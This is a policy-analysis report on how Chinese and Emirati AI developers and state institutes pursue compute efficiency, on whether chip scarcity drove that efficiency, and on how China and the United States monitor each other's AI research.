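The main saving DeepSeek reports for V4 is in running the model. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27 percent of the operations per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and 10 percent of the cache. V4 Flash needs 10 percent of the operations and 7 percent of the cache. The savings are smaller for short texts, where attention is a minor part of the computation.

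There is some evidence that DeepSeek saved compute in training too. V4 Flash took about a quarter less compute than DeepSeek-V3 by the 6ND rule, yet in DeepSeek's internal tests its base version (the model before post-training) beat V3.2's on most benchmarks. V4 Pro, however, took about three times as much compute as V3. If DeepSeek's chips worked at the same speed as before, training V4 Pro would have taken 8.2 million chip-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour.

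Large mixtures of experts can also waste compute when training becomes unstable. V4's error jumped suddenly during training, and the jumps recurred even after DeepSeek's engineers returned to an earlier state. They solved the problem by limiting extreme values inside the experts and routing tokens differently. The new routing slows training by about 20 percent, but DeepSeek switches it on only after a jump. Moonshot reported no such jumps in Kimi K2's training.

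Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of Kimi K2, meaning that it gets more capability from the same compute. Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that most of the new components are more efficient versions of existing ones. The exception is attention residuals, which are meant to improve the model by letting a layer draw directly on the outputs of earlier layers. DeepSeek V4 has a different change with a similar purpose.

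A 2.5-fold efficiency gain is not unusual for the year between Kimi K2, released in July 2025, and Kimi K3. Ho and colleagues estimate that the whole field gains 2.7-fold a year. The extra compute also mattered more than the efficiency gain. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on at least as many tokens as Kimi K2, it used at least 3.3 times as much compute. If it used as many tokens as V4 Pro, it used 6.9 times as much compute as for Kimi K2, or about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the same as GPT-4.

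It is unclear which chips trained either model. DeepSeek tested its software for V4 on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but that does not show which it used for training. Moonshot has not disclosed the type or number of its chips, according to 华尔街见闻. The publication supposes that Moonshot has thousands of chips from the H100's generation but no large installation of Nvidia's newer racks.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in July that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disputed the accusation (Stan, *White House*, 2026). If Kratsios is right, some of Kimi K3's apparent efficiency may have come from better hardware.

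In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described financing papers for 32 servers in the western city of Qingyang, at a rent of $64.8 million. Moonshot says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner. The papers date the deal to August, after Kimi K3's release, so the servers cannot have been used to train that model. Bloomberg estimated the rent at about 4.5 times the American rate. At that price, even a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency would leave Moonshot paying almost twice as much as an American developer for the same result.

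According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, with none from Nvidia. Within a month of its release in June, the model was among the three most used on the marketplace OpenRouter.

### Whether scarcity caused the efficiency

Many people believe that export controls forced Chinese developers to become efficient. Brendan Burke, an analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, says these developers looked for forms of attention that need less compute "instead of just throwing more compute at an inefficient technique", as American laboratories did at first.

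DeepSeek's engineering partly supports this. The company's software hides the delays caused by the H800's slow links, and V3 limited how many machines each token's experts could be spread across. A developer with fast links would have had less reason to do either. V4 dropped the limit once DeepSeek had better software.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the controls of October 2022, Chinese research shifted towards compression and towards ways of running and adapting models with less compute. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers also copied language-model code to work on it much more often. The increase was 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 among American developers. But the controls may not explain the shift in research, because ChatGPT appeared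 less than two months after them and changed research everywhere. A country that wants to use AI widely also has reason to study these methods, whether or not it is short of chips.

The history of these methods suggests that a shortage of compute was not the main reason they were developed. Google, which had plenty of chips, described a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021. Kimi Delta Attention extends a method that researchers at MIT and Nvidia published in 2024. Compressed attention is a Chinese invention, but most of the other methods have American or mixed origins.

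American developers also build efficient models. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight mixture of experts with 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active. It stores the experts in 4 bits, and OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100-hours for its training. At $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, less than DeepSeek-V3, though both estimates exclude research costs. The leading closed models are harder to compare because their developers don't publish the models' sizes or training costs.

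A shortage of chips does not by itself lead developers to efficient methods. India, Britain and most of Europe have fewer chips than China, and none has produced a developer comparable to DeepSeek. Finding efficient methods also takes compute. Moonshot tested its linear attention in a model with 48 billion parameters before using it in one 58 times as large. A developer with too few chips for such trials would have had to guess whether the method worked.

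Talent better explains why this happened in China. Jin and colleagues note that China publishes more AI research than any other country, and that its share of citations has risen sharply. The country has enough skilled engineers to staff many laboratories at once, and low-level programming for a particular chip depends more on skill than on money.

Open publication lets each laboratory start from the others' results. DeepSeek V4 uses Muon, a training method that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024 and Moonshot adapted to large models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses DeepSeek's compressed attention. DeepSeek also credits OpenAI's 2025 work for two of V4's smaller features. As a result, the laboratories' designs are becoming more similar. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares seven models from 2026 and finds that they typically use full attention in about a quarter of their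 layers, as Kimi K3 does.

Competition also pushes developers to cut costs. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, from Alibaba to the phone maker Xiaomi. Any cloud company can host an open-weight model, so its developer cannot charge much more than the cost of running it. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company measures how businesses use AI, told Fortune that Chinese models handle about 75 percent of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American models.

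Not all of these developers charge low prices. Kimi K3 launched at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that this was not a discount price, unlike DeepSeek's for R1 in 2025. A low price per token also may not mean a low total cost if a model uses more tokens for the same task, as Kimi K3 did at its highest setting.

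Scarcity probably influenced which problems Chinese engineers worked on, especially slow links and limited memory. Their skill, other people's published work and intense domestic competition contributed more to their success.

### Whether efficiency can replace compute

Chinese developers have about 10 percent of the American developers' compute but perform as if they had about 40 percent. If efficiency alone explained this, they would have to use compute four times as efficiently as the Americans. Efficiency gains over their own earlier models are not enough to explain the difference, because American models improve as well.

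Publication makes such an advantage hard to keep. If Chinese efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year and American laboratories made no progress of their own but copied every Chinese method after a delay, a fourfold advantage would require a delay of about 18 months (2.5^1.5 ≈ 4). Moonshot released Kimi K3's parameters, technical report and key software within two weeks of announcing the model. Rivals might still need months to test and adopt the methods, and they cannot see all of Moonshot's training data. But an 18-month delay is implausible, and American laboratories do make progress of their own. Public methods therefore account for only part of the factor of four. When everyone adopts them, followers reach a given level sooner and the leader moves further ahead.

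More efficient inference could also help by freeing chips for research. If a developer uses half of its compute to serve users and then needs 73 percent less for that work, as V4 Pro does with texts of a million tokens, it can increase its research compute by 73 percent. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, that equals about four months of growth. The real gain is smaller, because most requests are much shorter and people tend to use a model more when it improves. Three days after announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it was short of compute, according to Yicai.

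Even the most efficient Chinese developers want more chips and money. Stan reported in November that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says his company cannot afford to train the largest models. Moonshot plans to make its next model, Kimi K4, much larger than Kimi K3. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company is looking for more of Nvidia's advanced chips to train it.

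## State research institutes and methods that need less compute

Governments in China and the United Arab Emirates have founded institutes that look for ways to build advanced AI without the largest computing clusters. These institutes have built efficient small models, but none has built a frontier model. Several of their best-known systems start from a large model that a company had already trained, so they would be a poor fallback if larger training runs stopped bringing progress.

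### "Small data, big task" in Beijing

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is the Chinese institute most openly opposed to scaling up language models. Zhu Songchun, a computer vision researcher formerly at the University of California, Los Angeles, founded it in 2020. Beijing's city government, the national science ministry, and Peking and Tsinghua universities support it, according to Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2023). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that BIGAI had recruited about 30 leading scientists trained in the United States or Britain. Hannas (2023), in *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation*, told the US Congress that BIGAI aimed for a staff of 1,000.

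Zhu wants an agent that learns many tasks from few examples, whereas a language model learns one simple task, predicting the next word, from trillions of words. According to *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), he requires the agent to handle tasks that nobody defined in advance, set tasks for itself, and act on built-in values instead of patterns in data. He compares China's work on language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Tencent Tech reported that he was still criticising the scaling approach in July 2026, at his first appearance at China's World AI Conference since 2019.

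BIGAI's own systems depend on language models more than this suggests. Its LEO agent, which answers questions about three-dimensional rooms and plans actions in them, uses a language model adapted from Meta's LLaMA. In 2025 BIGAI and Tsinghua researchers published Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents programming problems, tries to solve them and learns from automated checks of its answers. The method needs no problems written by people, but the researchers started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens.

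### A brain-inspired language model

The Institute of Automation belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation. Its SpikingBrain models imitate nerve cells, which stay inactive until they have a signal to send. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lists funding from the Academy, the national science foundation, the city of Beijing and a Shanghai chip company. The researchers trained the models on several hundred chips from MetaX, a Chinese chip designer whose engineers co-wrote the paper.

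They made the smaller model, SpikingBrain-7B, in four steps:

1. They copied the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model from Alibaba.
2. They changed its attention. Half the layers now look only at the latest 4,000 or so tokens, and the other half use linear attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size.
3. They trained the changed model on another 150 billion tokens.
4. They converted the numbers that pass between layers into spikes.

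The last step uses two formulas:

V = mean(|x|) ÷ k and s = round(x ÷ V)

Here x is a number entering a layer, V is a threshold, k is a setting that controls how many spikes occur, and s is the spike count. If V is 0.4 and x is 2.1, s is 5, or 101 in binary. A suitable chip can then replace multiplication with two additions of the layer's weight, one for each 1 in the binary number, each shifted to match that digit's position. If s is zero, the chip does nothing. Inputs to SpikingBrain-7B's layers produced 1.13 spikes on average, and 18 percent produced none.

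Ordinary AI chips gain nothing from spikes, because they do the calculation whether or not there is a spike. Under assumptions they call idealised, Pan and colleagues estimated that a specialised chip would use 97.7 percent less energy for this arithmetic than a chip multiplying 16-bit numbers, and 85 percent less than one multiplying 8-bit numbers. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) simulated a chip design for the next version, *SpikingBrain2.0*, and found that spikes reduced power by 46 to 48 percent compared with 8-bit arithmetic, a useful saving but much smaller than the earlier estimate.

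The 2025 paper compared SpikingBrain-7B with its base and with other small models from 2024:

| Test (scores in percent) | SpikingBrain-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Falcon Mamba 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.8 | 74.2 | 65.7 | 63.2 |
| C-Eval, Chinese exams | 69.8 | 81.6 | 51.5 | 41.9 |
| ARC-C, school science | 43.3 | 44.0 | 52.0 | 47.5 |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 70.9 | 72.8 | 71.6 | 71.5 |

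These scores come from the model before the conversion to spikes, which lowered them by roughly another 2 percent. They are the institute's own results, though it has published code that lets others repeat the tests. A larger version, with 76 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, scored 73.6 percent on MMLU. Its base, the same Qwen2.5-7B, scored 75.3 percent in that set of tests, so the converted model still scored slightly lower despite having about ten times as many parameters.

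Pan and colleagues say they needed only about 2 percent of the data that training SpikingBrain-7B from scratch would take. This figure is correct for the conversion but excludes the original training of Qwen2.5-7B, the model they converted. By the 6ND rule, which estimates six FLOP per parameter per training token, the conversion took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, on top of roughly 7.6 × 10²³ for Qwen2.5-7B. SpikingBrain-7B therefore took slightly more compute in total than Qwen2.5-7B, and its scores were lower.

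The conversion made SpikingBrain-7B faster than its base model on long texts. With a million tokens of input, it produced its first word 26.5 times as fast. With 128,000 tokens, it was 1.4 to 2.8 times as fast, depending on the software.

The MetaX chips also did well, running at 23.4 percent of their peak speed during training, compared with 25.8 percent for Nvidia's A800. One run continued for more than two weeks without interruption. Yet the institute went back to Nvidia chips for SpikingBrain2.0. Converting Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and a version of it that can read images together took under 7,000 GPU-hours on A100s, which would cost about $13,000 at $2 an hour. The converted text model kept more than 95 percent of Qwen3-4B's average score.

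### Two institutes that also built large models

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), founded in 2018 with backing from the science ministry and the city government, began by building very large models, the opposite of BIGAI's approach. In 2021 it announced WuDao 2.0, a mixture of experts with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. WuDao never became widely used, but Tang Jie, who led the project, also founded Z.ai, and Yang Zhilin, who worked on it, later founded Moonshot. BAAI has probably contributed more to Chinese frontier AI through the people who worked there than through its own models.

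The US Commerce Department put BAAI on its trade blacklist in March 2025, so American companies need a licence to supply it. 雷峰网's *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the academy had moved from WuDao to a family of models called Wujie and was emphasising the physical world and the life sciences.

Shanghai's city government launched the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2020, which developed its first InternLM language models with the company SenseTime. The laboratory saves compute by filtering training data more strictly. InternLM3, released in January 2025, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. That works out to about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter of the compute used to train Qwen2.5-7B, and the laboratory reported about the same MMLU score for both. It built its much larger science model, Intern-S1, by training Alibaba's Qwen3 on 5 trillion more tokens, half of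 them scientific.

### Falcon and K2 Think in Abu Dhabi

Abu Dhabi's government founded the Technology Innovation Institute in 2020 and funds it. The institute trained its Falcon models from scratch on Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. The institute's main idea was that ordinary web pages make good training data if a developer removes duplicates and discards about nine-tenths of the rest. In 2023, Falcon 40B, trained on a trillion tokens with 384 chips, reached first place on the public leaderboard of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

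That result looked weaker after Hugging Face found that its version of MMLU had understated the score of Meta's LLaMA 65B. With the original scoring method, LLaMA scored 64 percent and Falcon 40B scored 56 percent, although LLaMA had used more than twice as much compute.

After the much larger Falcon 180B, the institute turned to small models. Falcon Mamba, released in 2024, replaces attention entirely with a fixed-size memory. The Chinese Academy of Sciences ran the tests in the table above, so they are an independent check on the model. Falcon Mamba came within three points of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with about a third of the training compute, but it was well behind Qwen2.5-7B.

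K2 Think comes from another Abu Dhabi state institution, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and has no connection with Moonshot's Kimi K2. Cheng, Fan and Hao (2025), in *K2-Think*, claim that with 32 billion parameters it matches or beats much larger models, especially in mathematics. Its developers started from Qwen2.5-32B and first trained it on long worked solutions that another model had written. They then gave it about 92,000 problems with answers that a computer can check. For each problem the model writes several solutions, and solution i gets the score

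A_i = (r_i − mean of r) ÷ standard deviation of r

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight solutions are correct, each of those scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the steps in high-scoring solutions more likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

When someone asks K2 Think a question, a second model first writes a plan. K2 Think then writes three answers, and a model picks the best. This takes extra computation, but chips from the American company Cerebras produce at least 2,000 tokens a second, so an answer of 32,000 tokens takes 16 seconds at most.

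| Test (number of problems) | K2 Think | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 90.8% | 89.6% | 91.9% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 81.2% | 84.6% | 82.5% |
| HMMT 2025 (30) | 73.8% | 81.9% | 83.5% |
| Omni-MATH, hard problems (173) | 60.7% | 57.8% | 53.2% |
| All 263 problems | 68.0% | 67.2% | 64.4% |

K2 Think's lead comes entirely from Omni-MATH, which supplies two-thirds of the problems. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that at least 87 of those 173 problems were in K2 Think's training data. Without Omni-MATH, K2 Think averages 82 percent, compared with 85 for gpt-oss-120b and 86 for DeepSeek V3.1. The Zurich group also objected that K2 Think had three attempts and outside help, while the other models had a single attempt. In the group's own tests, K2 Think did worse than OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b.

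K2 Think is a good result for its size, but Alibaba did most of the computation behind it by training its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. That took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than training DeepSeek-V3 did. In January 2026 the university released a 70-billion-parameter successor built on the university's own base model.

### Robots as a path to general intelligence

Many Chinese scientists expect general intelligence to come from embodied AI, meaning AI that acts in the world through robots, vehicles or simulations. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) explains their reasoning. Language models learn from descriptions of the world, whereas a robot can check what it has learned against the world itself. It can also collect new data without limit and share what it learns with other robots. This data would be valuable if text became scarce or stopped helping.

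Official support has grown quickly. In February 2025, Beijing's city government published a plan to put about 10,000 such robots to work and create an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). A week later, the premier's annual report to parliament mentioned embodied AI for the first time.

However, much of this effort relies on language models. In 2023 the industry ministry called for a robot "brain" based on large AI models, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming says a language model can serve as that brain. Beijing also wants robots for reasons unrelated to general intelligence. MERICS (2026) cites a growing labour shortage, rising wages and the wish to keep whole industries in China. Hannas and colleagues themselves say that embodiment will not automatically lead to general intelligence and that it is hard to tell how well skills learned in simulation carry over to real machines.

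### A hedge or a result of scarcity

In their January 2025 report, Hannas and colleagues warn that American companies have created a "monoculture" by betting almost everything on language models. If that approach stalls, a country that has funded several others can switch sooner. They compare this strategy with China's early support for solar panels, which led to its dominance of the world market. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) also commits the city to a range of technical approaches, and lists BAAI and BIGAI among four new institutes.

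Funding research into methods that need less compute is an inexpensive hedge. TMTPost's *Beijing Pours Money Into Building Global Innovation Hub* reports city grants of up to 30 million yuan for work on new chip designs and brain-like intelligence. A hundred grants of that size would total 3 billion yuan, or 0.3 percent of what Chinese companies are expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a developer with 0.3 percent less of it would fall behind by less than a day. The research also takes up the time of good researchers, which is a greater sacrifice than the money.

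The dates also make chip scarcity less likely as the main cause. BIGAI opened two years before the October 2022 American chip controls, and Hannas, citing a 2020 survey, counted some 30 Chinese laboratories and centres for brain-inspired AI. Scarcity is a better explanation for SpikingBrain, because Pan and colleagues wanted to show that large models could be trained without Nvidia chips. The Emirati institute had enough chips to train Falcon 180B and chose small models afterwards.

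Hannas and colleagues suggest that Chinese officials also like Zhu's approach partly because large language models are hard to censor, while a system with built-in values might stay within the Party's limits. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, likewise sees general AI as a top priority that would tie such models to the party-state. This seems to contradict Chan's view that Beijing mainly wants AI for its factories and public services, though part of the disagreement may be about terminology. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, found that the Chinese term usually translated as "artificial general intelligence" covers any broadly capable AI, whether or not it matches a human.

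The evidence that China is unusually sceptical of language models is thin. For the 2025 report, Hannas and colleagues reviewed 63 Chinese papers and picked 24 that addressed the models' weaknesses, but did not do the same for American papers. Tang Jie, one of the critics they quote, thinks scaling "still has a long way to go", and his company trains some of China's largest models. Their argument that language models lack any real mechanism for reasoning has also become less convincing, because progress at the frontier sped up once developers began training language models to reason at length.

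The policy is a sensible and inexpensive hedge, but the institutes have not yet given China much to fall back on. Converting Qwen models into more efficient ones still depends on how good the next Qwen model is.

Alternative designs could be better than ordinary ones even though none has produced a frontier model. Suppose that an ordinary design's removable loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.093), as Gundlach's team measured, where C is training compute. Suppose also that an alternative has 1.5 times as much removable loss at 10²¹ FLOP, but its loss falls faster, in proportion to C^(−0.12). The alternative catches up when (C ÷ 10²¹)^0.027 = 1.5, at about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is more than three times the compute of the largest known training run, so the alternative would do worse in every comparison anyone has so far been able to run, despite being better at larger scales.

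Researchers could detect such an advantage much earlier by measuring how fast the loss falls. They would have to train both designs from scratch on the same data at several sizes, because a converted model inherits most of its ability from the original model. Runs of 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP would cost about $250,000 per design at $2 per chip-hour. For embodied AI, the equivalent test is whether adding robot data improves a model at tasks unrelated to robots.

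The institutes' behaviour when chips are plentiful would help to show whether the policy is a deliberate hedge or a response to scarcity. If Beijing allowed large imports of Nvidia's H200 and the institutes then dropped their alternative methods to train ordinary large models, scarcity would be the better explanation. If they used the new chips to test the same methods at a larger scale, the policy would look like a deliberate hedge.

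## How China and the United States monitor each other's AI research

Developers can also save compute by finding out what their rivals have already tried. Much of what China and the United States know about each other's AI comes from material that anyone can read, buy or photograph. China has a large state organisation for collecting foreign research. The United States relies on a small testing office, its intelligence agencies and private groups, and critics say nobody combines their findings.

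### Open, commercial and secret sources

Open-source monitoring means collecting and analyzing public material. In June 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS published an assessment of models from seven Chinese developers (CNAS, 2026). Huxiu had published a Chinese translation by early September, so its readers could learn that American analysts put the Chinese lag at three to 12 months and wanted the Commerce Department to assess each major Chinese model within 72 hours of release.

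Commercial observation means learning from a rival's products, customers and suppliers. DeepSeek, for example, compared its V4 Pro model with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Governments can use the same sources. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor to find out why American companies were adopting Chinese models.

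Covert collection hides who is collecting or why. The same investigation cites federal findings that Chinese developers gathered answers from American models using false accounts and proxy networks, which disguise a user's location.

Some monitoring involves stealing secrets. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has also broken into Huawei's internal network, according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked. It is not publicly known whether the NSA has done the same to a Chinese AI laboratory.

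*China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019) describes many transfers of technology to China as "extralegal", because outsiders rarely see them and cannot tell whether they break the law. Some Chinese recruitment programmes, for example, let a scientist keep a job abroad while sending information to China. Hannas and Chang judged that the main routes for AI knowledge were not illegal, so prosecutions alone cannot stop most of these transfers. American laboratories published more of their best work then, so theft may be more important now.

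### China's science and technology intelligence system

China monitors foreign research under rules that date from 1958. According to a CSET study, the system helped the country develop nuclear weapons, and its leaders still rely on it for national decisions. CSET estimates that the system employs about 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives. CSET's proposal for an American counterpart gives a lower figure for China, more than 60,000 collectors and analysts, perhaps because it leaves out field staff. Both numbers cover every field of science, so presumably only a small share of the staff follow AI.

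Chinese institutes call what they collect *qingbao*, which means both information and intelligence. A librarian who summarises foreign journals and an analyst who looks for scientists to recruit both do *qingbao* work, often in the same institute. English translators have to choose one meaning, which can make a library sound like a spy agency or the reverse.

Hannas and Chang describe the parts of a chain that leads from a government priority to a laboratory:

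1. The State Council names a field. Its 2017 AI plan called for "special channels and policies" to recruit leading AI researchers, and for help with buying foreign companies.
2. Ministries write their own plans. In April 2018 the education ministry asked universities to set up joint AI laboratories with foreign partners and host international conferences.
3. Collectors search for useful work. Document institutes gather papers and patents, diplomats look for companies with useful technology, and talent spotters attached to laboratories and factories look for people.
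4. Analysts turn the results into digests, databases and answers to particular requests.
5. A ministry, laboratory or company uses them to choose a project, adopt a method or approach a researcher. Technology transfer centres and business parks for returning scientists help to turn the knowledge into products.

Some of China's monitoring reports are public. Between 2015 and 2020, Chinese science diplomats described foreign "cooperation opportunities" in 642 reports that CSET analysed, or about two a week. The Chinese Academy of Sciences publishes a monthly bulletin on foreign science policy. The Academy's policy institute, CASISD (2025), listed an American plan for Arctic research among the items in the bulletin's second issue of 2025.

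Hannas and Chang could trace priorities from State Council documents down to the agendas of Chinese professional associations abroad, but they usually could not trace a particular piece of collected technology back to the office that wanted it. They also found much of the collection network disorganised and duplicative.

It is unclear how often the government's collectors of foreign research have changed what a leading Chinese AI laboratory does. Engineers at DeepSeek and Moonshot cite American papers in their reports and have little need for a ministry's help in finding them. The state system is probably more useful to officials choosing which fields to fund, to smaller companies, and to anyone who wants to hire a scientist from abroad.

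### Supermind and the search for talent

Supermind is a platform in Shenzhen that uses AI to search the world's scientific literature and find experts. The city's International Science and Technology Information Center, which won approval in 2021, runs it. According to the centre's description of itself, translated in CSET's *International Science and Technology Information Center* (2024), researchers throughout the city have free access to six large foreign databases. One of the platform's services analyses papers, patents and news to identify trends. Another builds profiles of scientists and helps employers with "search, evaluation, recruitment, and hiring".

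Newsweek reported, citing one person with knowledge of the project, that it had cost $280 million, most of it from the city government. The centre advertises 300 million papers, 120 million patents and 130 million scholars. UNESCO counted fewer than 9 million full-time researchers in the world in 2018, so most of the 130 million must be students, part-time or former researchers, or people whom the database counts more than once.

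Supermind has some links to AI developers. Its network includes Pengcheng Laboratory, a state institute in Shenzhen that trains large models. Grants for work on Supermind have come from a fund connected with AMiner, a database of researchers that Tang Jie of Z.ai began building at Tsinghua University. But the centre's eight priority fields include "brain-like intelligence" and quantum physics but not language models. Supermind's value to Chinese AI is unproven, since neither of the two main public accounts of it, both from 2024, names an AI laboratory that has used it to choose a method or hire a researcher.

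In November 2024, Shanghai's Xuhui district launched a "global AI talent map" to identify leading AI researchers worldwide and match them to projects, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Xuhui district unveils global AI talent map* (2024). The district also offered teams of entrepreneurs up to 30 million yuan ($4.1 million).

Kevin Gamache, who oversaw research security at Texas A&M University, told Newsweek he had seen nothing comparable to Supermind. However, William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst and a former CIA officer, said some American companies already used similar tools and the CIA was developing one for open sources.

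### What the US government does

CAISI has the clearest public mandate to test Chinese models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations. CAISI is also supposed to assess how widely people use foreign AI, whether foreign models have security flaws or spread propaganda, and the state of international competition. Congress gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, $10 million for fiscal year 2026 to evaluate Chinese models and estimate the gap with American ones, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026); Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in a little over two hours.

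Open weights make monitoring much easier. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia H200 and B200 chips in the cloud, so DeepSeek never saw the test questions and could not treat the testers differently from other users. To test a closed Chinese model, CAISI would have to send its questions to the developer's servers.

In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes this as a pause while officials carried out a new executive order on AI. Despite the pause, CAISI and its British counterpart published their joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability in July.

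CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. The White House removed one director in April after four days, and the next resigned in July after three months. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to the Commerce Department in August that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship. Senator Budd, a Republican, had already asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, arguing that its research also helps American developers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

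The intelligence agencies publish much less. The CIA set up one centre for technology and another for China in 2021 (The Washington Times, 2023). The agencies' annual public assessment for 2026 calls China "the most capable competitor in the AI space", as quoted in BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*. That phrase does not indicate how many months China lags or how the agencies reached that judgment.

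DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026. The change could get intelligence findings about China to policymakers faster, but it also gives the official who oversees those findings a stake in the policies they support.

### What private groups contribute

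Private groups have produced most of the detailed public estimates of Chinese compute, including Epoch AI's, which are based on satellite images and customs records. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit, searches company registers, trade data and tax records for connections between Chinese companies and the military.

Commercial databases can miss many companies active in AI. CSET and the company Amplyfi used machine learning to search Chinese-language websites for such companies. Two high-quality commercial datasets did not label or describe most of the companies they found as AI-related.

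These groups publish their methods, so others can check their work, which is rarely possible with a classified estimate. But they cannot force anyone to give them information, and they depend on public records that the Chinese government could restrict.

### Proposals for a national centre

CSET mainly criticizes American monitoring of foreign science as "fragmentary" and too dependent on secrets. US intelligence agencies treat public material as support for classified reports, while their Chinese counterparts turn to it first. US law also makes it hard for the agencies to share information with universities and companies, or to compare foreign capabilities with American ones, which is necessary for estimating the AI gap.

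Hannas told a House panel in 2023 that American efforts were "frankly pathetic" and that he had sometimes counted only a handful of people who seriously followed Chinese technology (The Washington Times, 2023). He had built a CIA programme to track Chinese technology transfer and has long argued for more such work, so he is not a neutral judge. But the National Academies' *Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2022) reached a similar conclusion, finding that parts of the agencies' science and technology work were poorly suited to how research had changed.

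The reaction to DeepSeek offers some support for CSET's position, although it came from investors rather than intelligence analysts. DeepSeek published V3's technical report, which gave the model's chip-hours and cost, in late December 2024. Nvidia's shares lost about 17 percent of their value a month later, on 27 January 2025, after the release of R1 drew attention to those figures.

CSET proposes a National Science and Technology Analysis Center, independent of the intelligence agencies, as the National Science Foundation is. Its staff would use only open sources to help the government decide what research to fund, detect unwanted transfers and forecast new technologies. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, told a Senate committee that half of the staff should work around Washington and the rest near centres of innovation. SCSP, another think tank, instead proposes two bodies, one for open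 sources and one for economic and technological intelligence.

Congress has so far preferred strategies and reports:

- The intelligence law for fiscal year 2026, which the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) published, requires a strategy for sharing intelligence on emerging technologies.
- The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) would require a report on China's AI capabilities and chip supply within 180 days, and then every year for three years. A similar bill is before the House.
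- A draft House spending bill would have the State Department compare Chinese and American AI, including progress towards systems that improve themselves.
- The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a three-year trial in which the NSA would share threat information with frontier AI developers. The director of national intelligence would also have to analyse the risks of an AI export licence at least 90 days before the Commerce Department granted it.

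Only the first of these is law, and none would create an independent centre. The NSA trial would do the most to improve sharing, because laboratories are the most likely targets of theft and the best judges of what a stolen file is worth. The same Senate bill would abolish the intelligence agencies' chief data officer and their joint innovation unit, which gives little reason to think Congress wants a larger system.

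Staff numbers probably overstate the American disadvantage in monitoring AI research, because Chinese laboratories publish in English and release their model weights, and American companies have good commercial reasons to study both.

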